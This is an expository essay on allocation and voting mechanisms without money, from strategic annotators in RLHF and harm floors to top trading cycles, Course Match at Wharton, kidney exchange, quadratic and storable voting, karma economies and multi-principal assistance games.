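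These percentages depend on how well the researchers estimated each person's weights. In a sample of 200 people from Moral Machine, the weights predicted only 60 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Random errors in the weights make people look more divided than they are, so the loss of 41.8 per cent may be too high. The totals also depend on the earlier assumption that more consistent answers mean stronger preferences. Nobody in these datasets had a reason to lie, so the study measures the loss from using a truthful rule but not the benefit of preventing lies.

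On Community Alignment, random dictatorship, RLHF and the model with the highest total each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore consider maximising the total subject to *harm floors*, which set a minimum welfare for each person. The solution again maximises a weighted total, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the floor. A floor of zero, which leaves nobody worse off than coin tosses would, is always achievable and doesn't depend on anyone's units of utility.

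The floors removed the harm, but average welfare fell as the researchers raised the floors towards zero. A few annotators accounted for most of that loss, and leaving out any one of them would have made nearly everyone else better off.

Harm floors also reward a new kind of lie. Suppose everyone except Dana wants "yes" on two equally common questions. Dana cares equally about both, but wants "no" on the first and "yes" on the second. Answering "yes" to both leaves her exactly at zero, so the floor allows it. If she claims she hardly cares about the second question, the same answers appear to put her below the floor, so the model must answer the first almost at random, and she still gets her "yes" on the second.

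### When RLHF is truthful

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that anonymous RLHF, which pools all labels without recording who gave them, is strategyproof in a limiting case. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about annotators and the trained model.

If annotators never err, a label reveals which response a person prefers but not how strongly, so she can lie only by picking the response she likes less. When labels are noisy, she can also exaggerate the strength of her preference by answering more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that anonymous RLHF is then also open to manipulation, and that a larger exaggeration is always better for her.

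Exaggerating in this way hardly counts as lying in the everyday sense. Suppose an annotator's honest answers would favour a full answer over a refusal 73 per cent of the time. If she picks the full answer every time, she is still picking the response she prefers. She misreports only by the standard of a model in which honest people make mistakes. Alice's lie about warnings goes further, because it makes her reject responses she prefers, those with slightly more detail and many more warnings.

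The papers also differ in how the trained model uses its rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that seek the policy with the highest estimated reward, so a small change in the labels can switch the model from one response to another. In the other paper, the model chooses between two given responses at random, using the fitted probabilities. If training and deployment involve the same mix of queries, everyone's welfare is the same as if the developers answered each query by picking an annotator at random and following her choice. An annotator then can't gain on one pair by labeling another falsely.

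The public assistant shows how much this matters, even when annotators never err. Suppose annotators compare R, C, F and the clumsier full answer F′, and every pair is equally common. The 45 rank F just above F′ but can pretend to prefer F′. The table gives the expected utility of each of the 45, treating F′ as worth very close to 0 to them.

| What the assistant does | Honest labels | False labels |
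|---|---|---|
| Always gives the response with the highest reward | 0 | 0.20 |
| Draws from all four responses, in proportion to e^reward | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Chooses between two of the four, drawn at random | 0.29 | Very slightly less |

Lying helps the 45 in the first two rows but slightly hurts them in the third, because there the assistant gives F′ more often in place of F. A chatbot normally composes an answer instead of choosing between two finished ones, so the second row is closer to practice than the third. Drawing responses at random reduces this lie's gain from 0.20 to less than 0.02, but doesn't remove it.

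## Dividing goods and places without money

The hundred citizens share one assistant, so a response that pleases one group also reaches the groups that dislike it. Rooms, places on a course and donated kidneys are easier to allocate, because each goes to one person and the others usually care only about what they get. If two people each prefer what the other has, they can swap. Both gain, nobody else loses, and nobody has to judge which of them gained more.

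Economists call such things private goods. Preferences over private goods, like single-peaked preferences, are too restricted for the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to apply. For example, there are six ways to assign three rooms to three housemates, but a housemate who cares only about her own room is indifferent between the two assignments that give her the attic.

Suppose the housemates rank the rooms as follows:

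| Housemate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Alice | attic, balcony room, cellar |
| Bob | attic, cellar, balcony room |
| Carol | balcony room, attic, cellar |

### Trading what people already have

Suppose Alice now lives in the balcony room, Bob in the cellar and Carol in the attic. They could use *top trading cycles*, a procedure that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale:

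1. Each person points to the owner of the item she likes best, who may be herself.
2. Anyone who follows the pointers from owner to owner must eventually return to someone she has already passed, so there is at least one cycle. Everybody in a cycle takes the item she is pointing at and leaves.
3. The remaining people repeat the process with the remaining items.

Alice and Bob both point to Carol, and Carol points to Alice. So Alice and Carol swap rooms and leave the procedure. Bob, now alone, points to himself and keeps the cellar.

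The result is efficient if nobody is indifferent between items. Those who leave in the first round get their favourites. Those who leave in the second get their favourites among the remaining items, so they could do better only by taking something from a person who left earlier, and that person would be worse off.

Bob would like the attic, but he can't get it by lying, because Alice and Carol point to each other whatever he does. *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Roth, 1982) proved that no one can gain by lying under this procedure. If a chain of pointers leads to Bob, it stays in place until he leaves, because each member is waiting for the next one's item. He can complete a cycle with anyone in the chain at any time, so he loses nothing by first pointing to items he likes better.

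Roth also describes the outcome as a market. If rooms that leave in the first round cost 2 and rooms that leave in the second cost 1, each person ends up with the best room she could buy by selling her own. Coreno (2024), in *Some Characterizations of TTC in Multiple-Object Exchange Problems*, shows that top trading cycles (TTC) is the only efficient rule that leaves no owner worse off than she began and gives no owner a reason to shorten her list of acceptable items.

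The procedure needs only rankings and does not compare anyone's utilities. But Bob gets the cellar because he started with it, and if he had started with the attic, he would have kept that instead. Anyone who considers the result fair must also accept the starting positions.

### Choosing in a random order

If nobody owns the rooms yet, the housemates can use *random serial dictatorship*, in which they draw lots for an order and each person in turn takes her favorite of the rooms left. Unlike random dictatorship over common outcomes, this leaves something for the others to choose. Nobody gains by misreporting her preferences, because her report doesn't affect which rooms are left when her turn comes.

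According to Nesterov's *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (2014), random priority gives everyone the same chances as handing out the items at random and then running top trading cycles. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) identifies it as the only rule that meets three conditions: it treats people with identical preferences identically, every assignment it can produce is efficient, and an assignment doesn't become less likely when it moves up in everybody's ranking.

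There are six possible orders. Alice gets the attic in three, the balcony room in one and the cellar in two. Carol gets the balcony room in five and the cellar in one. If Alice values the attic at 1, the balcony room at 0.9 and the cellar at 0, her own chances are worth 0.65 to her, but Carol's would be worth 0.75. Alice therefore has reason to envy Carol, even though both had the same chance of each place in the order.

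Random serial dictatorship can also assign chances inefficiently. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin 2001) calls a set of chances *ordinally efficient* if, judging by rankings alone, no other set is better for some people and worse for nobody. Manea (2009) recounts the paper's four-person example, in which the rule fails this test.

Suppose there is a fourth housemate and a fourth room, which everyone ranks last. Two people rank the attic first and the balcony room second, and the other two reverse that order. All four rank the cellar third. Each person gets her first choice with probability 5/12, her second choice with probability 1/12, and each of the other two rooms with probability 1/4.

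Someone gets her second choice when the person who shares her tastes chooses first and she chooses next. Before the draw, the two pairs could trade their chances of getting second choices. Each person would then have a 1/2 chance of her favourite and no chance of her second choice, which all four prefer whatever their exact utilities. After the draw, nobody who holds a second choice can find anyone willing to trade. This kind of waste can't occur with three people and no ties in their rankings.

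### Sharing probability at equal speed

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's remedy is the *probabilistic serial rule*. It treats each room as a cake made of probability, and everyone eats at a speed of one cake an hour. Each person starts with her favourite and, whenever a cake runs out, moves on to her favourite of those left. After an hour, the fraction of each cake she has eaten is her chance of getting that room.

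With the original three housemates, Alice and Bob finish the attic after half an hour, when half the balcony room is left. Alice joins Carol there, and Bob starts on the cellar. The balcony room runs out 15 minutes later, and all three spend the last 15 minutes on the cellar.

| Housemate | Random order: attic, balcony, cellar | Probabilistic serial: attic, balcony, cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
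| Bob | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Carol | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |

A single lottery over complete assignments can produce these chances. Half the time, Alice gets the attic, Carol the balcony room and Bob the cellar. Otherwise, Bob gets the attic, and a coin toss decides whether Alice or Carol gets the balcony room.

Alice no longer envies Carol, because at every moment Alice is eating the room she ranks highest among those left. The rule also removes the waste, because no trade of chances could help everyone in it. In such a trade, each person would give up a share of one room for a share of a room she likes better. She would have started eating the worse room only after the better one ran out, so the room she receives must have run out before the room she gives up. If the trades form a circle, each room would have to run out before itself, which is impossible.

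However, Carol can now gain by lying. Suppose she values the balcony room at 1, the attic at 0.9 and the cellar at 0. Honesty gives her 0.75. If she claims to like the attic best, she eats a third of it and still gets half the balcony room, for a total of 0.8. This hurts Bob, whose chance of the attic falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

*Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) reports Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that, with four or more people, no rule based on rankings is ordinally efficient and strategyproof while also treating people with the same ranking equally. Nesterov notes that this conflict weakens when there are many copies of each item, such as places at the same school. The waste under a random order and the gain from lying under the probabilistic serial rule then both shrink towards zero.

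### Zhou's impossibility theorem

Rules that ask for utilities as well as rankings run into a similar limit. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more people and as many items, no rule has all of these properties:

- It is strategyproof.
- No other set of chances would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's.
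- People with the same utilities get the same expected utility.

*Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) gives a short proof of a stronger result. For the housemates, the proof starts from a case in which all three like the attic best. Alice and Bob also place some value on the balcony room and none on the cellar, while Carol values the cellar but not the balcony room.

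Under the three conditions, the rule must give each of them a 1/3 chance of the attic. Whichever of Alice and Bob values the balcony room more, compared with the attic, must get it the other two thirds of the time. The one who values it less gets each room with probability 1/3. If Alice values the balcony room at 0.6 and Bob values it at 0.5, Bob's expected utility is 0.5. He could raise it to 0.67 by claiming to value the balcony room at 0.7, so the rule isn't truthful after all.

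The 0.6 and the 0.5 each measure how much of a chance at the attic a person would trade for the balcony room. Rescaling that person's utilities doesn't change this rate, so the two numbers can be compared without comparing Alice's welfare with Bob's. Efficiency depends on these rates of exchange, which people can misstate.

Letting people choose in a random order is truthful and treats them equally, but it can be inefficient. A fixed order is truthful and, if there are no ties, efficient, but it always favours the same people. Anno also shows that no truthful and efficient rule can even guarantee everyone at least the value of an equal chance at every item.

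### Markets with equal budgets

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a rule that keeps efficiency and fairness but gives up truthfulness. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of receiving items. Each item has a price for a 100% chance of getting it, and smaller chances cost proportionally less. Each person buys the combination of chances she likes best within her budget, and her chances must add up to 1. The organisers look for prices at which the chances that people buy of each item also add up to 1.

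Suppose all three housemates now rank the rooms attic, balcony room, cellar. Alice values the balcony room at 0.8, and Bob and Carol value it at 0.2. A random order and the probabilistic serial rule both give everyone a 1/3 chance of each room, worth 0.6 to Alice and 0.4 to each of the others.

In the market, each person has a budget of 1, and the prices are 2 for the attic, 1 for the balcony room and 0 for the cellar. Alice buys the balcony room. Bob and Carol each buy half the attic and take half the cellar for free. Alice gets 0.8 and the others get 0.5 each, so all three are better off than under the other rules.

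Nobody envies anyone else, because all three had the same budget and faced the same prices. Alice could have bought Bob's chances and chose not to. The scale of anyone's utilities doesn't matter either, since doubling all of Alice's wouldn't change what she buys.

Equal budgets replace a comparison of utilities with a judgement about fairness. If the damp cellar would make Carol ill but only annoy Bob, she still gets the same budget as he does. The housemates could give her a larger one, but they would then have to decide how much more her need should count.

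The market isn't truthful, because Alice can gain by misreporting her utilities. Prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 would also work, and she would prefer them because she could then get a 3/4 chance of the balcony room and a 1/4 chance of the attic, worth 0.85 to her. If she claims to value the balcony room at 0.4, these become the only prices that work. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, also point out that this market needs people's full utilities, whereas the probabilistic serial rule needs only their rankings.

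### Budgets for whole schedules

When students want bundles of courses, giving them exactly equal budgets may leave no prices at which demand matches supply, even approximately. Suppose there is one seat and two students both want it above all else. If each has 100 tokens, both can afford the seat at a price of 100 or less, and neither can at a higher price. If one has 101 tokens, only that student can afford it at a price of 100.5.

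In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed a mechanism with slightly unequal budgets. Students report their preferences over schedules, the mechanism assigns the budgets at random, and a computer searches for prices. Each student then gets the best schedule within her budget.

This allows some envy, but only envy that would disappear if one course were removed from the other student's schedule. Suppose you have 100 tokens and envy a classmate whose five courses cost 101. At least one of them cost 20.2 or more. You could have afforded the other four, so you must like your own schedule at least as much as those four.

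The prices also balance supply and demand only approximately. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, explain that prices can always be found that keep the sum of the squared surpluses and shortages of seats, taken over all courses, to at most half the number of courses times the largest number of courses a student takes. With 300 courses and at most eight per student, the limit is 1,200, enough for an error of two seats in every course. The limit doesn't grow with class sizes, so the errors matter less as classes get larger. In a large market one student can hardly affect the prices, so she has little to gain by lying.

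### Course allocation at Wharton

The Wharton School, where about 1,700 business students chose among up to 350 courses, adopted Budish's mechanism in autumn 2013, replacing an auction in which students bid with tokens. To keep courses within their seat limits, Budish and colleagues added a step that raises the prices of overfull courses. Another step lets students exceed their budgets by up to 10 per cent to fill empty seats. In spring 2014, empty seats in courses with a positive price made up 0.07 per cent of the value of all seats, measured by price.

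| | Last year of the auction | First year of Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found the system effective or very effective | 24% | 53% |
| Students who agreed that it allocates classes fairly | 28% | 65% |
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses (autumn) | 32% | 13% |
| Second-year students with three or more of them (autumn) | 5% | 0% |

The survey figures come from Budish and Kessler (2016), *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*. They compare different years without a control group, so other changes at the school may have contributed. The paper discloses that Budish has an equity stake in a company that Wharton later set up around the software. Goodwill towards a new system is a less likely explanation for the spread of expensive courses than for the survey figures. But that spread doesn't show equality between all students,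 because Wharton gave second-year students larger budgets than first-years.

Nobody can rank hundreds of millions of possible schedules, so students gave courses scores of up to 100 and could add or subtract points for particular combinations. To test whether this was accurate enough, Budish and Kessler ran an experiment with 132 Wharton students before the school made its decision. The students scored 25 courses, and most then chose between pairs of complete schedules. Their scores predicted 84 per cent of these choices, and 92 per cent of those where they had a strong preference. But three quarters of the students contradicted their own scores at least once, and at least half made no adjustments for combinations.

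These errors removed much of the mechanism's advantage. Judging by the scores, 79 students did better under Budish's mechanism and 35 did better under the auction. When students compared the two schedules directly, only 56 consistently preferred the one from Budish's mechanism, while 42 consistently preferred the auction's. That difference alone is weak evidence, but Budish's mechanism also came out ahead in six of the eight experimental sessions and tied in the other two. It also produced less envy, with 40 students envying fewer schedules under it and 23 under the auction.

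Students found it harder to report how much they liked courses than to report which they liked better. Some also complained that the mechanism was a "black box". The students had no stake in the results of the experiment, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their real schedules.

Most undergraduate programmes also reserve seats for particular groups. Kornbluth and Kushnir (2024), in *Undergraduate Course Allocation*, designed a market with artificial money that accounts for these priorities. Using preferences estimated from a university's data, they found the market would improve satisfaction and fairness compared with a common system of reserved seats.

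### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Buying a kidney is illegal almost everywhere, but two such patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. According to Budish and Kessler, doctors discovered this idea in the late 1990s, and economists later helped them turn improvised swaps into an organised search for more matches.

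A kidney patient with a willing donor is like a housemate who already has a room, so top trading cycles can find exchanges among many patient-donor pairs. No patient ends up with a kidney she ranks below her own donor's. Patients and their doctors only need to rank the available kidneys, without putting a price on any of them.

Hospitals prefer to carry out all the operations in a cycle at once, because a donor might withdraw after her own patient has received a kidney. A cycle of three pairs takes six operations, so programmes may allow only short cycles.

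A kidney exchange that allows only swaps between two patient-donor pairs may have no stable outcome. Suppose there are three pairs. The first patient likes the second donor's kidney best, the second likes the third's, and the third likes the first's, but each would accept either of the other two donors' kidneys. A three-way exchange would give all of them their favourites. But after any swap between two pairs, one of the patients prefers the kidney of the donor left out, and that donor's patient would gladly swap with her. Roth noted in 1982 that problems in which people from a single group must pair up can lack a stable solution.

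Matching also doesn't settle who should come first when there are too few kidneys. If the first pair could swap with either the second or the third, the patient in the pair left out has to wait. A programme can maximise the number of transplants without comparing patients, but either swap gives two transplants. Choosing between them by lot, waiting time or medical urgency requires the same kind of judgement as giving the housemates equal budgets.

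## Paying with votes, credits or effort

People who share an AI assistant, a road or a supply of donated food usually make several decisions together. Each person can give way on some decisions in return for more influence over others, and her choices show which decisions matter most to her.

Suppose Alice and Bob must answer yes or no on two issues. Alice gains 10 from a yes on the first and 1 from a yes on the second. Bob gains 1 from a no on the first and 10 from a no on the second. A vote on either issue ends in a tie. If they toss a coin for each issue, each expects to gain 5.5 in total. If Alice decides the first issue and Bob the second, each gains 10.

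Nobody has to compare Alice's utility with Bob's to see that both prefer this arrangement. Rescaling either person's utilities wouldn't change this.

Honesty is also in their interest if each is asked to name the issue that matters more to them. Each decides the issue they name, unless they name the same one, in which case they toss a coin for each issue. If Bob names the second issue, Alice gets 10 by naming the first and expects 5.5 by naming the second. If Bob names the first, she expects 5.5 by naming the first and gets 1 by naming the second.

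### Quotas for strong preferences

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005), Jackson and Sonnenschein extended this idea to almost any kind of group decision. In one of their examples, two people repeatedly choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person's gain from choosing *b* instead of *a* is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and they want to choose the option with the higher total utility.

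If asked for the numbers, both people would always report a 2 or a −2. Voting, with a coin toss for ties, gives each person her preferred option 75 per cent of the time, however much she cares. Choosing by the true totals would raise that share to 87.5 per cent when she cares strongly and lower it to 62.5 per cent when she cares weakly, which would leave both people better off on average.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism collects reports on many such decisions at once and requires each person's reports to match the expected frequencies. With 100 decisions, a person must report each of the four numbers exactly 25 times. If Alice calls a weak preference strong, she has to call a strong one weak in another decision.

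They proved that the cost of getting honest reports almost disappears as the number of decisions grows. The target can be any rule that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. With enough decisions:

- there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the quotas allow, and the mechanism almost always makes the decision that the target rule would make;
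- anyone who reports this way gets close to her target utility, whatever the others do;
- every other equilibrium also gives everyone close to the target utility;
- groups can gain almost nothing by lying together.

To see why efficiency matters, suppose Alice could gain by systematically swapping her reports of 1 and 2. Everyone else would face the same mix of reports from her as before, so they would be no worse off. The designer could then have built the swap into the target rule and helped Alice without hurting anyone else, so the rule wasn't efficient.

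The quotas force some errors. For example, Alice may strongly prefer *b* in 29 of 100 decisions and have to misreport four of them. The share of forced errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* decisions, so a hundredfold increase in decisions makes it about ten times smaller. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the published paper's definition of approximate truthfulness. The correction required a looser bound on the number of lies, but the theorem still holds.

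The theorem assumes that the decisions are copies of the same problem, that utilities add up across them, and that preferences are independent between people and between decisions. The designer must also know how often each person has each preference. The public assistant does not fit these conditions well. A citizen who wants it to refuse questions about climbing probably wants it to refuse questions about free diving too. If the operators set her quotas by assuming that she wanted refusals on half of all risky topics, she would have to ask for full answers on the other half, even if she wanted refusals there too.

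As with payments, getting honest reports doesn't settle how much each person should count. The designer could give Bob's numbers double weight in the target rule, and the mechanism would carry out that rule just as well.

### Storable votes

In 2002, Alessandra Casella, an economist at Columbia University, proposed a simpler scheme that needs no quotas for particular preferences. With *storable votes*, people can save votes from one decision and use them on another. In a related version, everyone votes as usual on several questions and can add one bonus vote to any one of them.

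Suppose the hundred citizens vote between a refusal and a full answer on each of ten risky topics, one of which is climbing. Without bonus votes, the full answer wins on climbing by 55 to 45. With bonus votes, refusal wins if at least 11 more people use theirs on climbing to support refusal than to oppose it. That can happen if the 45 care most about climbing and the other 55 care more about some other topic.

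In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested storable votes in a laboratory. The participants didn't find the best strategies, which are hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when they cared more. This was enough to bring the results very close to what the theory predicted for perfect play.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey responses to simulate elections with a bonus vote. Minorities with particularly intense preferences had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When a minority won, there was an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total welfare rose. The benefit was smaller and less reliable when majorities and minorities cared equally.

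### Votes that cost their square

*Quadratic voting* gives each citizen a budget of credits and charges her the square of the number of votes she casts on an issue. With 100 credits, she can cast 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another, because 64 + 36 = 100. If she spends all her credits on one issue, she gets 10 votes.

The number of credits a voter spends on an issue is the square of the number of votes she casts on it, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. The sixth vote takes 11 credits and the eighth takes 15. If every vote took the same number of credits and had the same chance of changing the result, she would put all her credits on the issue she cared about most.

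Suppose the outcomes of two issues are worth *u*₁ and *u*₂ to her, and each vote has the same small chance *q* of being decisive. She chooses her votes *v*₁ and *v*₂ to maximise

*q*(*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂), subject to *v*₁² + *v*₂² = 100.

When she has cast *v* votes on an issue, one more vote costs about 2*v* credits, so the last credit she spends gains her *qu*₁/2*v*₁ on the first issue or *qu*₂/2*v*₂ on the second. These gains are equal at the best split, since otherwise she could do better by moving a credit from one issue to the other. Therefore *v*₁/*v*₂ = *u*₁/*u*₂, and her votes are proportional to the strength of her preferences. A citizen with utilities of 4 and 3 casts 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second.

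If Alice and Bob vote this way, Alice casts 9.95 votes for yes on the first issue and Bob casts 0.995 for no. The numbers are reversed on the second issue, so each gets 10 again. But if one issue looks close and the other hopeless, *q* differs between them, and people have a reason to move credits to the close one.

In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money. Votes therefore measure willingness to pay, which favours the rich just as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism does. Giving everyone the same budget of credits removes that advantage but imposes a common scale. If each person has 100 credits, counting the votes gives the same result as rescaling each person's utilities so that their squares add up to 100, then summing them. Like variance normalisation, this gives people equal influence whether they care a lot or a little overall. Suppose Carol gains 1 from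 a yes on one issue and cares about nothing else, while Dan loses 100 from it and has just as much at stake on another issue. Carol casts 10 votes for yes and Dan casts 7.07 against, so Carol wins.

The quadratic rule also rewards collusion. If Alice and her friend Erin each care about a different issue, each can cast 10 votes on her own issue. If they agree to split their budgets equally between the two issues, each casts 7.07 votes on both, so each issue gets 14.1 votes. Fake accounts are a worse problem, because one account with 400 credits can cast 20 votes on an issue, while four accounts with 100 credits each can cast 40 in total. Operators of an assistant with anonymous users would find this hard to prevent.

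Whoever sets the agenda can also weaken a group. Suppose a citizen casts 10 votes, the most she can cast on one issue, on an issue worth 3 to her. The organisers then add a proposal that would leave her worse off by 4. To oppose it, she casts 8 votes on the new issue and only 6 on the old one, even though she cares about the old one as much as before.

Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared storable votes and quadratic voting with majority rule, using two samples of California residents and four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They resampled each group's answers to create 10,000 simulated sets of elections. Both systems let minorities win some elections and produced higher average welfare than majority rule. A working paper from the same study, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, reports that quadratic voting produced higher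 average welfare than storable votes, but also more minority victories that lowered total welfare. The ranking of the systems held under several plausible rules of thumb for how people spend their votes. However, any comparison of average welfare relies on a common scale for the respondents' preferences.

### Truckloads of food

Feeding America, a non-profit network of American food banks, has used an artificial currency to allocate donated food since 2005. Before that, it used a formula based on poverty rates and the size of each food bank's area, and offered shipments to whichever food bank was at the top of the list. It supplied only about a tenth of the food that the food banks handed out and knew little about the rest, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank that already had plenty.

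The economist Prendergast (2017), who helped design the new system, describes how food banks began to bid for truckloads with a "fake" currency called shares. Food banks get the same number of shares per client, and the highest bidder wins each load. According to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), the auctions still run twice a day, and the network redistributes the spent shares daily. A food bank that lets others win today keeps its shares and can bid more later.

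The bids revealed preferences that the formula had left out. In *Free Markets in Donated Food*, Lusk (2017) quotes Prendergast's observation that food banks would bid almost as many shares for a pound of cereal as for 50 pounds of produce. A food bank with good local sources of cereal could save its shares for something else, and one with few shares could still get a lot of produce. Food donations rose by over 100 million pounds after the change, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase the auctions caused.

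The economist Altmann used the bids to estimate the welfare gain from the new system. He couldn't observe how much food each food bank had in stock, so he used its recent winnings to infer how its needs changed. He found that the new system was worth as much to the food banks as 32.7 per cent more food under the old one. Most of the gain came from allocating food in batches instead of one load at a time. A system without a currency might therefore have achieved much of the gain by letting food banks choose among several loads.

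Equal shares per client, like the housemates' equal budgets, don't reflect differences in need. To favour a city where hunger is worse, Feeding America would have to give that city's food banks more shares, and it would need evidence from outside the auctions to decide how many.

### Karma and repeated auctions

Researchers have proposed similar currencies for other shared resources. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fast lanes on a highway. Each day, drivers bid *karma* tokens that they can't trade or sell. The highest bidders use the fast lanes and pay in karma, which the system shares out among all the drivers. Someone who uses the slow lane on an ordinary day has more karma for the morning of a job interview.

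They argue that money would often be less acceptable. William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing in New York in 1952, but Manhattan introduced it only in 2025, with a peak toll of $9 instead of the planned $15. They also prove that under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma system maximises the Nash product of people's long-run utilities. Maximising this product doesn't require a common unit for different drivers' urgency.

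*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested karma on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were repeatedly paired at random to bid for a resource they needed with varying urgency. Karma made almost everyone better off than random allocation did, although participants didn't bid optimally. Participants whose bids were, on average, within about one unit of the optimum gained the most, but even those who were off by three or four units gained. Commuters would have more at stake than these participants, and more time to look for ways to exploit the rules.

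*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) studies what each user can guarantee herself in a repeated auction. Everyone starts with a budget of credits. The highest bidder in each round gets the item and pays her bid in credits, which are then destroyed. Suppose two people with equal budgets share a laboratory machine, and each needs it urgently on a random 10 per cent of days and has no use for it otherwise. If they alternate, each gets it on half of her urgent days. If they bid for it in a long enough auction, each can secure it on about 95 per cent of her urgent days, losing it only on half the days when both need it.

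This guarantee holds even if all the other users coordinate against her. It assumes that people's needs are independent from round to round and that each person knows how often hers arise, though the organisers don't need to know. Csóka also shows that, in the long run, no other way of sharing the item could improve everyone's expected utility by more than 28.3 per cent. Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't affect this bound, because it compares each person's utility only with her own.

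Most of these schemes allocate an item to one person at a time, but the public assistant's behaviour affects everyone. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a template for repeated decisions about goods that several people can use together. In each round, the organisers run a mechanism designed for money but collect the payments in credits. Each good costs one credit to provide, so the total budget limits the number of rounds in which they can provide one.

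### Payment by wasted effort

Credits have no use outside the mechanism, so people will spend them all on something. A budget therefore shows which item a person wants most, but not whether she wants any item very much. Making people wait in a queue or fill out long forms does reveal this, because they could spend that time on other things.

Hartline and Roughgarden developed a theory of such payments in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008). A payment in money goes to somebody else, but nobody receives the hours a person spends in a queue. The organisers should therefore maximise what people gain from the items minus what they waste to get them.

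Suppose an item is worth 10 hours of waiting to Alice and 9 hours to Bob. In a second-price auction where people bid hours of waiting, Alice wins and waits 9 hours, so she is only 1 hour better off. Tossing a coin would produce an average gain of 9.5 hours with no waiting. If the item were worth only 1 hour to Bob, the auction would produce a gain of 9 hours, compared with 5.5 for the coin.

Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, show how badly each method can do on its own. Suppose 100 people want one item, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of valuing it at 100 and otherwise values it at 1. Credits do no better than a lottery here, because everyone spends her whole budget on the only item, so the expected gain is at most 1.99. If the organisers give the item to the first person willing to waste 1 unit of effort to claim a value of 100, the expected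 gain is about 63.

Effort does worse when there are many items and each person is likely to want at least one of them a lot. In another example, with 1,024 people and 1,024 items, letting people claim their favourites without payment gives each an average gain of about 6, while separate auctions paid for in effort give each at most 2. Cai and colleagues prove that the better of the two methods achieves at least 1/3.80 of the greatest possible gain, provided that people's values are independent and having one item never makes another more valuable. Organisers need to know roughly how those values are distributed to tell which method is better.

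Using effort to measure how much people care also compares them in a questionable way. An hour in a queue is a greater burden for a nurse with two jobs than for a retired person, so the nurse may give up on an item that would help her more. If the assistant's operators counted only objections with a 500-word explanation, they would filter out citizens who barely cared, but they would also favour those who find writing easy.

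### Actions that are costly to fake

Waiting in a queue wastes honest people's time too. It would be better to learn from actions that help an honest person and burden only someone who is pretending. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) explored this possibility for AI systems.

An *assistance game* is a model in which an AI system tries to help a human without knowing at first what she wants. With only one human, both have the same goal, so she has an incentive to teach the system her preferences. In a *multi-principal* assistance game, the system tries to maximise the sum of the rewards of several humans, called principals. Each principal cares only about her own reward, so she may act as though she had different preferences.

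In the version that Fickinger and colleagues study most closely, the humans act first, and the system then infers their preferences and acts itself. Each human *i* chooses her action to maximise

β × (her reward from her own action) + (her expected reward from the system's action).

Here β measures how much her own action matters to her compared with the system's. (It is unrelated to choice precision, which has the same symbol.) If β is zero, her action is only a message, and Gibbard's theorem applies. Annotators are close to this case, because their labels usually affect them only through the model.

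Suppose each human takes one action and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. A human who chooses anything but her favourite action gives up at least β, and can gain at most *M* by changing what the system does. If β is greater than *M*, her favourite action is therefore her best choice, whatever the others do and whatever rule the system follows. The system can then choose among more than two outcomes without a dictator.

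Smaller values of β also help. Fickinger and colleagues consider plurality voting with three voters and three options, where ties are broken at random and each voter's utilities add up to 1. With β = 0, a third of all possible sets of utilities give a voter a reason to vote for her second choice in some situations. With β = 1, only a ninth do. Suppose a voter's utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other voters votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote leads to a tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she gains 0.07 by switching to her second choice. If she also has to live with the option she votes for, she loses 0.1 by switching, which is more than she gains.

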